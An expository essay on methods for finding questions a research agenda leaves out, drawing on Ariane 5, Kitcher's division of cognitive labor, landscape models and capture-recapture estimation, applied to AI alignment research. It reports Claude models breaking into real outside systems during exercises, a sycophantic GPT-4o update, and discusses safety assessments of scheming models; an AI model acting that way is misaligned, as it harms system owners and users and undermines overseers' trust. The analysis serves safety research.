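# Adversarial collaboration, rival teams and paid critics as ways to find the questions a research agenda leaves out

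## What a research agenda can leave out, and four ways to look for it

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field, laboratory or funder is working on or plans to work on. Scientists have many ways of checking answers, such as peer review and replication. Checking the list of questions is less familiar, and the methods that might help were mostly developed for other purposes, such as settling disputes or catching errors. Researchers who disagree can run a joint study, called an adversarial collaboration. Rival teams can pursue the same goal from different starting assumptions. An institution can ask outsiders to review its plans, and a funder can pay critics to look for what everyone is neglecting. Finding missing questions matters a good deal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, because one leading plan is to hand much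 of the research to AI systems.

On 4 June 1996, for example, the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The nine-member Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the failure to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's attitude and motion (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). Engineers had carried the unit over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine in its software, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format with a maximum of 32,767. The number stayed below that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster. The number overflowed and the unit shut down. Its backup, running the same software, had shut down a moment earlier.

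The supplier tested the unit against every environmental factor, beyond what Ariane 5 required. At another site, engineers repeatedly simulated the complete flight, on normal and degraded trajectories, but with software in place of the two real units. Nobody ran a real unit through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, and the Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault before launch.

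Several people had come close to the missing test. Planners originally wanted to use the real units in the flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Engineers looking for conversions that might overflow found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they reasoned that it could not get too large, which was true of the old rocket. The reviewers, some from outside the project, did not notice that the tests left out this case.

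A body of research can be judged on whether each result is right and on its coverage, meaning how much of what matters to the goal its questions address. Coverage is a property of the whole set of results and makes sense only relative to a goal. The Ariane 4 flights and the environmental tests were good evidence for what they tested, but repeating them more carefully would not have helped, because neither covered the new trajectory. It is also easier to confirm a gap in coverage than to rule one out. If a reviewer says that nobody ran the unit on the new trajectory, the engineers can check, but a claim that nothing is missing gives them nothing specific to check.

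As with Ariane, testing of the Boeing 737 MAX left something out. The plane crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed the automatic system that pushed the nose down. Boeing had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator, but not the false sensor reading that could trigger it. The pilots in the simulator therefore never met the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the false reading also set off on the real flights. Boeing was testing how pilots respond to the movement, whatever its cause, but the accident crews had to respond to the movement and the warnings at once.

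### Three kinds of gap

Agendas leave questions out for different reasons, and the reason matters for what would bring the question back.

An unworked question is one that people in a field can already state but almost nobody works on. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences for research on two possible harms of heavy AI use: deskilling, where people lose abilities they hand over to AI, and addiction. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, over 2,000 concerned AI safety, and 10 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Two were about addiction and none about deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but a tenfold undercount would still leave only about a hundred. Both harms get plenty of attention in the press and in other academic literature, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the neglect.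 Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute it to regulation, commercial incentives, the difficulty of measuring such harms, the appeal of easy publications, and industry's influence over academic research, though they concede that this list rests heavily on their own perception. If they are even partly right, telling AI researchers that deskilling exists would change little.

A single company can also leave out an important question. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their anger and doubts, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and a few expert testers felt something was off. But no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy, and the existing measurements looked good.

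A disputed question is one that one camp of researchers considers open and important and another considers settled or irrelevant. One example is the danger from a superintelligent AI that pursues the wrong goals. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that aligning such a system is an important unsolved problem, and acknowledge in a footnote that people disagree about how large the risk is. Anyone who thinks the risk is negligible will see research on it as wasted effort. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the literatures on AI ethics and AI safety, and its findings suggest how much the topics that camps study can differ. Algorithmic management in the workplace and unequal climate impacts appeared mostly in work on AI ethics, while most research on reading a model's internal mechanisms appeared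 only in work on AI safety. That pattern alone does not make these disputed questions, since a camp may ignore a question without rejecting it.

An unseen question is one that matters to the goal but that nobody in the field has yet stated. Examples can be identified only in hindsight, and even then it is hard to be sure that nobody had raised the point. A plausible recent one comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. The company already knew of milder forms of the behavior, such as reasoning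 that conveniently favors finishing the task, but it had not anticipated this situation. It has since added such exercises and expects that other gaps remain.

A check on an agenda may expose one of these kinds of gap but not another. Two camps that argue will more or less automatically raise the questions they dispute, but there is no obvious reason why they should raise a question that neither has thought of. We therefore need to establish which kind of gap each check can expose.

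### Four checks

In an adversarial collaboration, a format the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed, researchers who disagree design a study together. They agree in advance on what each side predicts and what result would count against it, usually with a neutral arbiter to handle disagreements over method. Funding typically comes from a research grant or a foundation that wants the dispute resolved. The researchers produce a shared set of data and a joint paper, sometimes with separate commentaries in which each side interprets the result.

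Rival research programs are teams or schools that pursue the same broad goal from different core assumptions. They need not cooperate or even talk. One funder may pay for both as insurance, or different funders may back different schools without any plan. Each program produces its own results and list of questions, and comparing the lists shows what one team works on and the other does not.

A red-team review is a review by people whose job is to find what is wrong with a plan or missing from it. Most often the institution that owns the plan commissions and pays for the review, so it can also pick the reviewers and decide what they see, but a government or an outside funder can commission one instead. The reviewers report their findings and recommendations, and the institution decides what to do about them. The reviewers' brief matters a great deal. After the Ariane 5 failure, the inquiry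 board asked for reviewers from outside the project who would weigh the substance of the arguments rather than confirm that the verifications had been done.

A paid critic is a person or group funded to criticize an agenda without having to answer to the people who run it. The funder might be a philanthropist, a public body, or the criticized organization itself, if it gives up control of the money. Paid critics choose their own targets and can keep working for years, while a review team disbands after its report. Unlike a devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against a position, a paid critic may sincerely think the agenda is wrong. Paid critics produce public arguments and sometimes a list of questions they think everyone has neglected.

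### Why AI raises the stakes

All four checks predate AI and were meant for agendas written by people. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider what happens as automated researchers take over, meaning AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and report results with little human direction. In the early stages, people still set the targets and judge whether the experiments are broad enough. Later, the agents also invent the research directions and metrics, and people are roughly in the position of a funding body evaluating its grantees' work.

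In the plan examined here, today's AI agents and human researchers together study the next model and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment can be badly wrong even if every agent is honest, because producing it involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment errs systematically on them. They focus on two. The first is judging how much stand-ins such as honesty tests reveal, which is necessary because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. The second is combining many pieces of evidence that are not independent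 of one another. In a footnote, they also include steering a body of research, which involves judging whether the research is broad enough. They don't argue separately for this question of coverage, but their general case applies to it. They cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through, as an example of a whole field misjudging what to believe and what to work on.

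Human research already has these weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues think errors will be harder to spot in AI research, for five reasons. Developers train agents to win human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be those that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would make and no reviewer would look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model that it is being tested. Agents will produce so much work that reviewers will have to hurry. Some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding. And copies of one agent share weights, training data and training methods, which may make their work more correlated than that of human researchers.

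To illustrate the correlation problem, they imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rest on the same unproven theory of how AI agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose each paper's test gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model is not scheming and 40% of the time if it is, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. Ten reassuring results, treated as independent, cut the chance of scheming to about 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, and a scheming model would then also pass each test 80% of the time, the same ten results leave the chance of scheming at about 9%. A hundred more such papers would leave it at about 9% too, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the theory, which none of them tests. Every one of those papers could be correct, and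 the agenda would still be missing a question about the theory.

In most fields, later work or plain failure eventually exposes such mistakes. The Ariane investigators had wreckage to examine and a next flight to prepare for. On this argument, alignment has no safe equivalent, because the failure that exposes an over-optimistic assessment may be the deployment of a dangerous model. Agents would therefore have to do the fuzzy tasks well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues describe two possible ways to achieve this and regard both as unsolved. One is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over to tasks they cannot. The other, scalable oversight, breaks a hard judgment into pieces that people can check. Success so far does not settle whether agents can do fuzzy tasks well, since *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026)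 covers only problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

One assumption behind the argument is that the first agents are not scheming, so it covers only honest errors, and sabotage would be an extra problem. Another is that a safety assessment needs many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues grant that combining the evidence would be less difficult if a few decisive experiments were enough. The claim about feedback is open to some dispute. The Claude incidents revealed a hole in Anthropic's tests, and the company could repair it afterwards, so developers can still learn from the failures of present models without intolerable harm. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they worry about models more capable than people.

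The assumption that matters most for the four checks is that AI outputs are more correlated than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues say they "may" be, inferring this from how developers build the agents. Human researchers also share training, fashions and funders. A laboratory could bring in agents from another developer, which would remove the shared weights but perhaps not the shared data. Researchers can measure how alike such systems are, and the results would show whether a second AI system can serve as a rival or critic of the first or would mostly leave out the same questions.

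## Theory: when competition spreads researchers across more questions

Philosophers of science were studying what a field gains from rivals long before AI agents could do research. They start from the idea that sensible people who see the same evidence tend to choose the same approach, which leaves nobody working on the second most promising one in case the first fails. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) analyzes when a community would do better to divide its researchers among approaches, and how this might happen without anyone assigning them.

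### Ten researchers, two lines of work

In a small example of the form Kitcher used, ten researchers share a goal and can work on line A or line B. If n people work on a line, its chance of success is 0.6(1 − 0.5^n) for A and 0.4(1 − 0.5^n) for B. The 0.6 and 0.4 are the chances with unlimited labor. The part in brackets is the fraction of that chance that n people achieve, which is a half for one person, three quarters for two and seven eighths for three.

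A beats B at every team size, so researchers who simply pick the better line all pick A. Their chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^10), or about 0.60. The tenth person adds only about 0.0006 to that. Working alone on B, the same person would have a 0.2 chance, and the chance of at least one success would rise to 0.68. The best split is six on A and four on B:

- A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 1/64), about 0.59.
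- B succeeds with probability 0.4 × (1 − 1/16), about 0.38.
- If the lines succeed or fail independently, both fail with probability 0.41 × 0.625, about 0.26.
- At least one therefore succeeds with probability of about 0.74.

To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods could work. The two chances then add up, and the split would give about a 0.97 chance of success. The benefit of a rival method therefore depends heavily on how likely it is to fail when the favorite fails.

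Now suppose that both lines rest on the same assumption, and neither can work if it is false. Let each line keep the overall chance it had before, so that nobody who looked at A or B alone would notice a difference. If the assumption has an 80% chance of being true, then A succeeds with probability 0.74 and B with probability 0.47 when it is true. At least one then succeeds with probability 0.86, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.69. The gain shrinks further as the shared assumption becomes shakier:

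| Chance that the shared assumption is true | All ten on A | Six on A, four on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At 60%, the assumption accounts for all of A's risk apart from a small shortage of labor, so B has almost no chance of succeeding where A fails. A funder would pay for two teams but get the insurance value of one. The ten imaginary safety papers that Bowkis and colleagues describe have the same defect, because they all rest on one theory of how AI agents behave. The ten researchers need somebody to test the assumption, which neither line of research does.

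### Prizes, credit and races

In the example, competition can move people to B without anyone assigning them. Suppose success wins a prize, and everyone on a successful line is equally likely to win it. With all ten on A, each has about a 6% chance. The first to switch to B would have a 20% chance, so somebody will switch, and others will follow. The movement stops with six on A and four on B, where each person on A has a 9.8% chance, each on B has 9.4%, and anyone who switched would do worse. Kitcher's vain researchers therefore reach the best split, while high-minded ones who care only about which method is better all stay on A.

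Competition does not always spread researchers across more questions. Kitcher also considers lines of research where the first few people achieve very little. Suppose that 100 researchers all work on line A, and that each line needs thirty people to reach its full chance of success. Under Kitcher's formula for slow starts, one researcher who moves alone to line B has about a 0.13% chance of the prize, against 0.6% for staying. Nobody leaves, although A needs only thirty of its 100 people to reach its full chance of success. If a laboratory director moves ten people together, each of them has about a 1% chance, so moving is better for them than staying. Kitcher concludes that a little autocracy in laboratories can make a field more flexible. Slow starts may also explain why some questions remain unstudied, since the first person to take one up may get nothing for years. If so, a grant that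 moves a whole group would help more than a prize for individuals.

Science already has something close to Kitcher's prize. The priority rule gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and little or none to anyone who makes it even a month later. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains the rule as a way to distribute effort among research programs to society's benefit. Society gains little from a second discovery of the structure of DNA. Because the rule gives little or no credit for coming second, researchers have a reason to consider a less crowded approach, where they might still be first.

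The same rule can also draw far too many people to one question. Suppose that a famous question carries credit worth 10 units, and that n researchers have a 1 − 0.5^n chance of answering it. If ten people work on it, each can expect about 1 unit, but the tenth raises the expected value of the whole effort by only 0.01. That person still benefits from joining unless another question offers more than about 1 unit. So several laboratories in a field may race for the same result and neglect questions that would bring modest credit. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only a handful of AI conference papers on deskilling and addiction. If such work earns little credit, a rule that settles who gets the credit will do little to attract people to it.

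The priority rule also discourages replication, because the person who repeats an experiment is never first. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that credit depends partly on how news travels through a community, which can put marginalized groups at a disadvantage. This could narrow the range of questions studied if people outside the main networks are more likely to bring unusual ones.

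Kitcher's prize-seekers also know how many colleagues work on each method and what each method's chances are. *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) uses simulations to weaken the assumptions behind Kitcher's and Strevens's results. The results did not hold up, and under some conditions they reversed. The mathematical case for dividing researchers among methods still stands, but there is less reason to trust that ambition alone will produce the right division.

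### Searching a landscape

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), the same two philosophers, Weisberg and Muldoon, had already simulated scientists who don't know the odds in advance. The scientists move around a grid of 101 by 101 patches. Each patch stands for one approach to a topic, meaning a research question and the instruments, methods of analysis and background theories used to study it. The height of a patch represents how significant the resulting truths would be. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. The scientists start at random places on the flat ground and learn the height of a patch only when one of them visits it.

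In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, scientists called "controls" ignore one another and try to walk uphill. "Followers" move to the best neighboring patch already visited. "Mavericks" prefer unvisited patches and turn back if they find themselves going downhill. Ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of runs, taking 80 steps on average, while ten followers never found both. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured the share of worthwhile patches that anyone had visited, which is close to a research agenda's coverage. Four hundred mavericks reached 90% within 200 steps, while 400 followers got stuck at 17%. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the figure to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks lead followers to better patches.

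Much of this rested on programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the original code used "greater than or equal to" where the published rule had "greater than". As a result, a lone follower on flat ground would step onto a new patch, step back because the old one was just as good, and repeat this forever. A separate bug made the controls stand still 98% of the time on flat ground.

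Once the follower rule was corrected, mavericks did not help followers explore. A hundred followers covered 23% of the worthwhile ground by themselves and 21% alongside fifty mavericks, so any gain in the total came from the mavericks' own exploration. Mavericks were also no longer especially good searchers. After 500 steps, 100 mavericks had covered 37% of the worthwhile ground, compared with 74% for 100 working controls. A community can also spread out when everyone in it follows the same rule. Alexander and colleagues tested a "swarm" whose members all swerve away from nearby colleagues and occasionally guess the way uphill. A hundred of them typically found both summits in 37 steps, compared with 54 for the mavericks.

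Alexander and colleagues raise a more general objection, which better code would not fix. Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape has two smooth hills, where good approaches lie next to other good approaches, so a colleague's success helps show where to look. On a rugged landscape, where a method may work only in combination with several others, copying a colleague's improvement made no difference or did harm. Nobody knows in advance which kind of landscape a real field has.

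Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, objected instead that a community of only mavericks beat every mixture in the original figures, so it is hard to see why anyone would choose to be a follower. Thoma attributed this result to two features of the model. Followers spent much of their time repeating other people's work, which had no value in the simulation, and everyone could see and move only one patch at a time. Under the second restriction, an economist would be unaware of any work more than a couple of months' study away.

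In Thoma's version, nobody deliberately repeats work. "Explorers" head for the unvisited patches furthest from anyone else's, and "extractors" head for the unvisited patch nearest to someone else's best find. When everyone could move only one patch, explorers alone did better than mixtures early on. After 50 steps, forty explorers had found 15% of the total significance, against 8% for an even mixture. Once scientists could see and move three patches or more, mixtures did best, and their advantage grew with the distance, up to the ten patches Thoma tried. Mixtures' results also varied less from run to run. After 150 steps, the results of all-extractor groups varied about four times as much as those of groups with 40% explorers.

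Thoma also found that when scientists could see and reach the whole grid, extractors crowded onto the higher hill as soon as someone found it and neglected the lower one. At a range of ten patches, each extractor discovered over four times as much as each explorer. Explorers helped the community despite this, so somebody has to pay them for something other than their output. That is an argument for funding researchers who work away from the crowd, whether they are academics or AI agents with different starting directions. The argument depends on how well the grid represents real research, though, and Thoma's explorers were useful because other researchers could see what they found and change course.

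### Keeping an unpopular option alive

In the 1920s and 1930s most geologists rejected continental drift, because calculations seemed to show that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it. Kitcher thinks their stubbornness was good for geology, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this kind of situation in 2010, using stomach ulcers as the motivating case. Doctors had suspected both excess acid and bacteria since the 1870s. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but the stain he used shows the relevant species poorly. Few people worked on the bacterial theory again until Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979. Warren and Barry Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the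 bacteria cause most ulcers.

In Zollman's model, each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. Each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials of whichever method currently looks better, then updates on those results and on the results of the colleagues they hear from. If everyone hears from everyone, an unlucky run can persuade the whole community to drop the better method at once, and then nobody produces the evidence that would bring it back. If the scientists sit in a ring and each hears only from two neighbors, the misleading results spread slowly, and somebody is probably still using the better method when its results improve. Rings settled on the better method more often than fully connected communities did.

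Stubbornness can also keep scientists from dropping a method too soon. If two scientists both expect a 50% success rate and then see eight successes in twelve trials, one with a weakly held opinion might move to 60%, and one with a strongly held opinion only to 52%. When Zollman gave everyone very strong opinions, the fully connected community became the most reliable, because nobody dropped a method too soon and everyone eventually saw enough evidence to correct their opinions. Stubborn scientists in a ring did badly, and often had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concludes that a community needs "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for it to test its options and then disappears.

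Other modelers have found that the result about communication appears only in some settings, mainly small communities choosing between nearly equal methods, and they consider cutting communication a poor recommendation in general. Philosophers who went back to the medical literature also argue that researchers had mostly given up on bacteria before Palmer published. In a later survey, Zollman (2025) describes the relationship between network structure and belief as "quite complex". The safer lesson is that a field can lose a good option because nobody is producing evidence about it any more. Paying a few people to keep studying it would guard against that without limiting communication.

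### Rivals with different starting points

In these models, the options are given in advance. Two older arguments from the philosophy of science concern where options come from and why different teams might come up with different ones.

Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists work within research programs. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to question, and a belt of lesser hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. The core also largely determines which problems they take up next. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity, asked where an unseen planet might be, and found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted path, many looked for another unseen planet, closer to the Sun, but there wasn't one. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a different theory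 of gravity and no extra planet.

Lakatos called a research program progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions prove correct, and degenerating if its adjustments only explain failures after they happen. He thought a failed prediction was not enough reason to abandon a program until a better rival existed, so fields should have rival programs and protect young ones for a while. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit. A program that is falling behind may always recover, so the standard doesn't determine when to abandon it. This is a problem for a funder who has to decide whether a struggling school will be vindicated, as continental drift was, or is wrong.

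Alignment research has something like hard cores too, such as the premise about superintelligence from which Bowkis and colleagues start.

Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) argues that data count as evidence for a theory only with the help of background assumptions, which can go unnoticed when everyone shares them. Anthropologists who believed that hunting by men drove human evolution took chipped stones as evidence of hunting. Others, who thought gathering by women was central, took the same stones for tools to dig up roots and prepare plants. They also had reason to ask about objects that rot and leave little trace, such as baskets and digging sticks. If every anthropologist had shared the hunting assumption, checking the stones more carefully would not have exposed it.

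Longino therefore wants criticism from people whose background assumptions differ, and lists four conditions for it to work. A community needs recognized places for criticism, it has to change in response, critics and the people they criticize need some shared standards, and qualified people should have roughly equal intellectual authority. This could give cranks a permanent claim on everyone's attention, and how far the shared standards keep them out depends on who sets the standards. Critics can expose only assumptions they do not share. If every critic and researcher has had the same training, the assumptions it gave them stay hidden, and the critics will be about as useful as line B in the bottom row of the table.

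### Options fixed in advance

Kitcher takes a set of rival theories or methods as given and asks how to divide people among them. Strevens likewise considers how to divide effort among what Rubin and Schneider call "pre-existing research programs". Zollman's scientists have two methods and never invent a third. These models are about people leaving a known option too early or never taking it up, so they apply to questions that are disputed or that no one is working on.

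The landscape models come closer to representing discovery, because the scientists in them do not know how significant a patch is until someone visits it. But Weisberg and Muldoon defined the whole grid in advance, and a maverick reaches an untried approach by taking one more step in a direction that already exists. An unvisited patch is therefore much like a known question that nobody is working on. A question nobody has thought of would be more like a dimension missing from the grid, which the scientists could not find by exploring patches. The model also leaves out disputed questions, because everyone in it agrees on how significant each patch is.

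Bedessem (2018) makes the related objection that such models overlook the different levels of objectives in real research and how funders actually pay for it. A funder may divide its money sensibly between two methods for making AI systems honest without asking whether honesty was the right target. Lakatos and Longino give reasons to expect that rivals with different assumptions will raise questions the others have not thought of, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

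## Theory: what the overlap between two searches says about what both missed

When two rival teams each list what an agenda leaves out, the overlap between their lists is a clue to how much both missed. There may be little left to find if nearly everything on one list is also on the other, and probably a lot if the lists barely overlap. Biologists turned this idea into a formula, called capture-recapture, to count animals when they could not catch them all. Software engineers later used it to estimate how many defects remained in a document after several people had inspected it separately. They sometimes knew the true number of defects, so they could check how wrong the estimates were.

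### The formula

A biologist catches n1 animals, marks them, releases them and lets them mix with the rest. She then catches n2 animals, of which m carry a mark. If marked animals make up the same share of the second catch as of the whole population N, then m/n2 = n1/N, so N = n1 × n2 / m.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, recounts how the mathematician George Pólya reached the same formula in 1975 by thinking about two proofreaders. If a text has N errors and the proofreaders catch fractions p and q of them, they find about pN and qN errors. If they work independently, about pqN errors appear on both lists. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives about N. The fractions cancel out, so nobody has to know how good the proofreaders are.

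Suppose that team A lists 40 gaps in a research agenda, team B lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 gaps in all. The teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 of these, so neither has found the other 42.

The formula is biased when the numbers are small, and it fails when the lists share no items, because m is then zero. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature*, recommend a correction by D. G. Chapman for small samples: N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. For the two teams it gives about 97, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 129, so between 7 and 71 gaps could be left. With lists this short, the estimate is rough even if all its assumptions hold.

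Now suppose the teams think alike and 24 gaps are on both lists. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46, so only 4 appear to be missing. The interval also shrinks, to about 46 to 55, so the sponsor of the two reviews gets a more reassuring answer that looks more precise. But the true total may still be 100, with 54 gaps unfound.

The estimate would be too low if, say, the teams' shared training let them see only 50 of 100 gaps. If team A finds 40 of those 50 and team B finds 30, without talking to each other, they will share about 40 × 30 / 50 = 24. The overlap then gives an estimate of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which is the number of gaps these teams could have found. It leaves out the questions that neither team could think of, because those have no chance of getting onto either list.

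### Where research questions break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. Spoor and colleagues note that if an item on one list is more likely than others to be on the second, the estimate comes out too low. This will usually happen with research teams that read the same papers and trained in the same departments. The estimate can also come out too high. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, a report on software inspection, inspectors find more defects in common when they collaborate and fewer when they specialize. A sponsor who asks one team about technical gaps and another about social ones will get two lists with almost no overlap and an estimate that is far too high.

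Each team should also be equally likely to find every gap. One team can be better than the other, but if some gaps are easier for both, both will tend to list those, and the overlap will make the lists look more complete than they are. For example, any competent reviewer of AI research could point out that few people study deskilling, which the press often discusses. Before the Claude incidents, far fewer would have thought of an exercise that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality.

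The estimate also requires a clear rule for when two gaps are the same. Matching is easy for marked animals and fairly easy for typing errors, but not for research questions. If team A lists "effects of AI on professional skills" and team B lists "whether doctors who use AI get worse at reading scans", somebody has to decide whether to count one gap or two. A strict reader who finds 8 matches instead of 12 will estimate 150 gaps, and a generous one who finds 16 will estimate 75.

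The measured overlap between peer reviews depends on how broadly their criticisms are categorized. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) sorted reviewers' checkable criticisms of papers at NeurIPS 2021, a large AI conference, into categories. With 50 broad categories, 22% of one reviewer's criticisms matched something in another review of the same paper, compared with 2% with 6,000 narrow categories. But 12% of criticisms also matched a review of a different paper when the categories were broad, so many of those matches were meaningless.

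Finally, the formula assumes that every listed gap is real and that the agenda doesn't change between searches. Neither assumption is safe here. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to check concrete criticisms against the papers, and it judged that the paper clearly refuted 18% of them. If 10 of the gaps that only team A listed turn out not to be gaps, the estimate drops from 100 to 75. Disputed questions inflate the estimate too, because one camp will list them and the other never will. Agendas also change, so two reviews a year apart partly cover different things.

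Shared blind spots lower the estimate of what both searches missed, while specialization and dubious items raise it, and the sponsor sees only the net result.

### The record in software inspection

In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting fake defects in a program and counting how many the testers found. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. A year later S. L. Basin used two testers instead and treated the defects the first one found as the marked animals. Researchers at Bell Labs applied the method to inspections of design documents in the early 1990s. They did not know the true number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

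Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, had a better test. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had searched eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Briand and colleagues formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared the results of six estimators with the true totals. The estimates were usually too low. No estimator was good enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best of the reasonably stable ones was still more than 27% too low in the median case. With four or more, the best estimators, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had median errors of 5% to 16%. Some estimates were far too high, including one from three inspectors that was fifteen times the true number.

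A sponsor with two rival reviews is like a manager with two inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated this case with 30 defects, running each of 48 combinations of inspector ability and defect difficulty 1,000 times. Of the six estimators they tested, only Chapman's always produced an estimate. When both inspectors were able and every defect was easy, its median estimate was exactly right.

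When 20 of the 30 defects were hard to find, the median estimate was 14, which is 53% too low. The same two able inspectors would each find about nine defects, five of them the same, for a total of about 12. El-Emam and Laitenberger also tested whether the estimate would lead a manager to the right decision, which was to have the document inspected again if the pair had found less than 57% of the defects, the average for real inspections. The pair had typically found 41%, but the estimate led to the right decision in only 1.9% of runs. The simulated inspectors were completely independent, so the variation in difficulty was enough to make the estimates misleading.

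Little overlap can also lead to estimates that are too low when the lists are short. In the runs where all 30 defects were hard, the median estimate was 73% too low. If two inspectors each find two defects and none match, Chapman's formula gives 3 × 3 / 1 − 1 = 8, the highest estimate possible from two lists of two.

El-Emam and Laitenberger still recommended Chapman's estimator, because in most conditions it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. They admitted that decisions based on it were often less than 70% accurate. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tried to improve the method by grouping errors by how many readers had found them and estimating each group separately. One way of grouping reduced the underestimate, and another overestimated. *Capture-recapture in software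 inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) concluded that most studies had evaluated the estimators and that the field needed more experience of using them in practice.

If a sponsor wants to estimate how many questions were missed, four or five small reviews are probably a better use of money than two large ones. The NASA result may not apply to research agendas, because the inspectors were looking for defects of a familiar type that somebody had already found.

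### Literature searches, the web and peer review

The method seems to work best on literature searches. Spoor and colleagues compared a database search for clinical trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine* with a hand search of the same issues. They estimated that there were 160 trials, of which the two searches together had missed two (range zero to six). A published article is easy to identify, and the two searches missed articles for unrelated reasons. The database had indexed some articles badly, and the people searching by hand overlooked others. Two teams of researchers from the same field are unlikely to miss things for such different reasons.

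In 1998 Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between six search engines to estimate how many indexable pages the web had. They warned that the figure was a lower bound, because an engine was more likely to hold a page that other engines held. Dobra and Fienberg reanalyzed the data in 2004, allowing for some pages being harder to find, and got an estimate about 2.5 times as large, according to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026).

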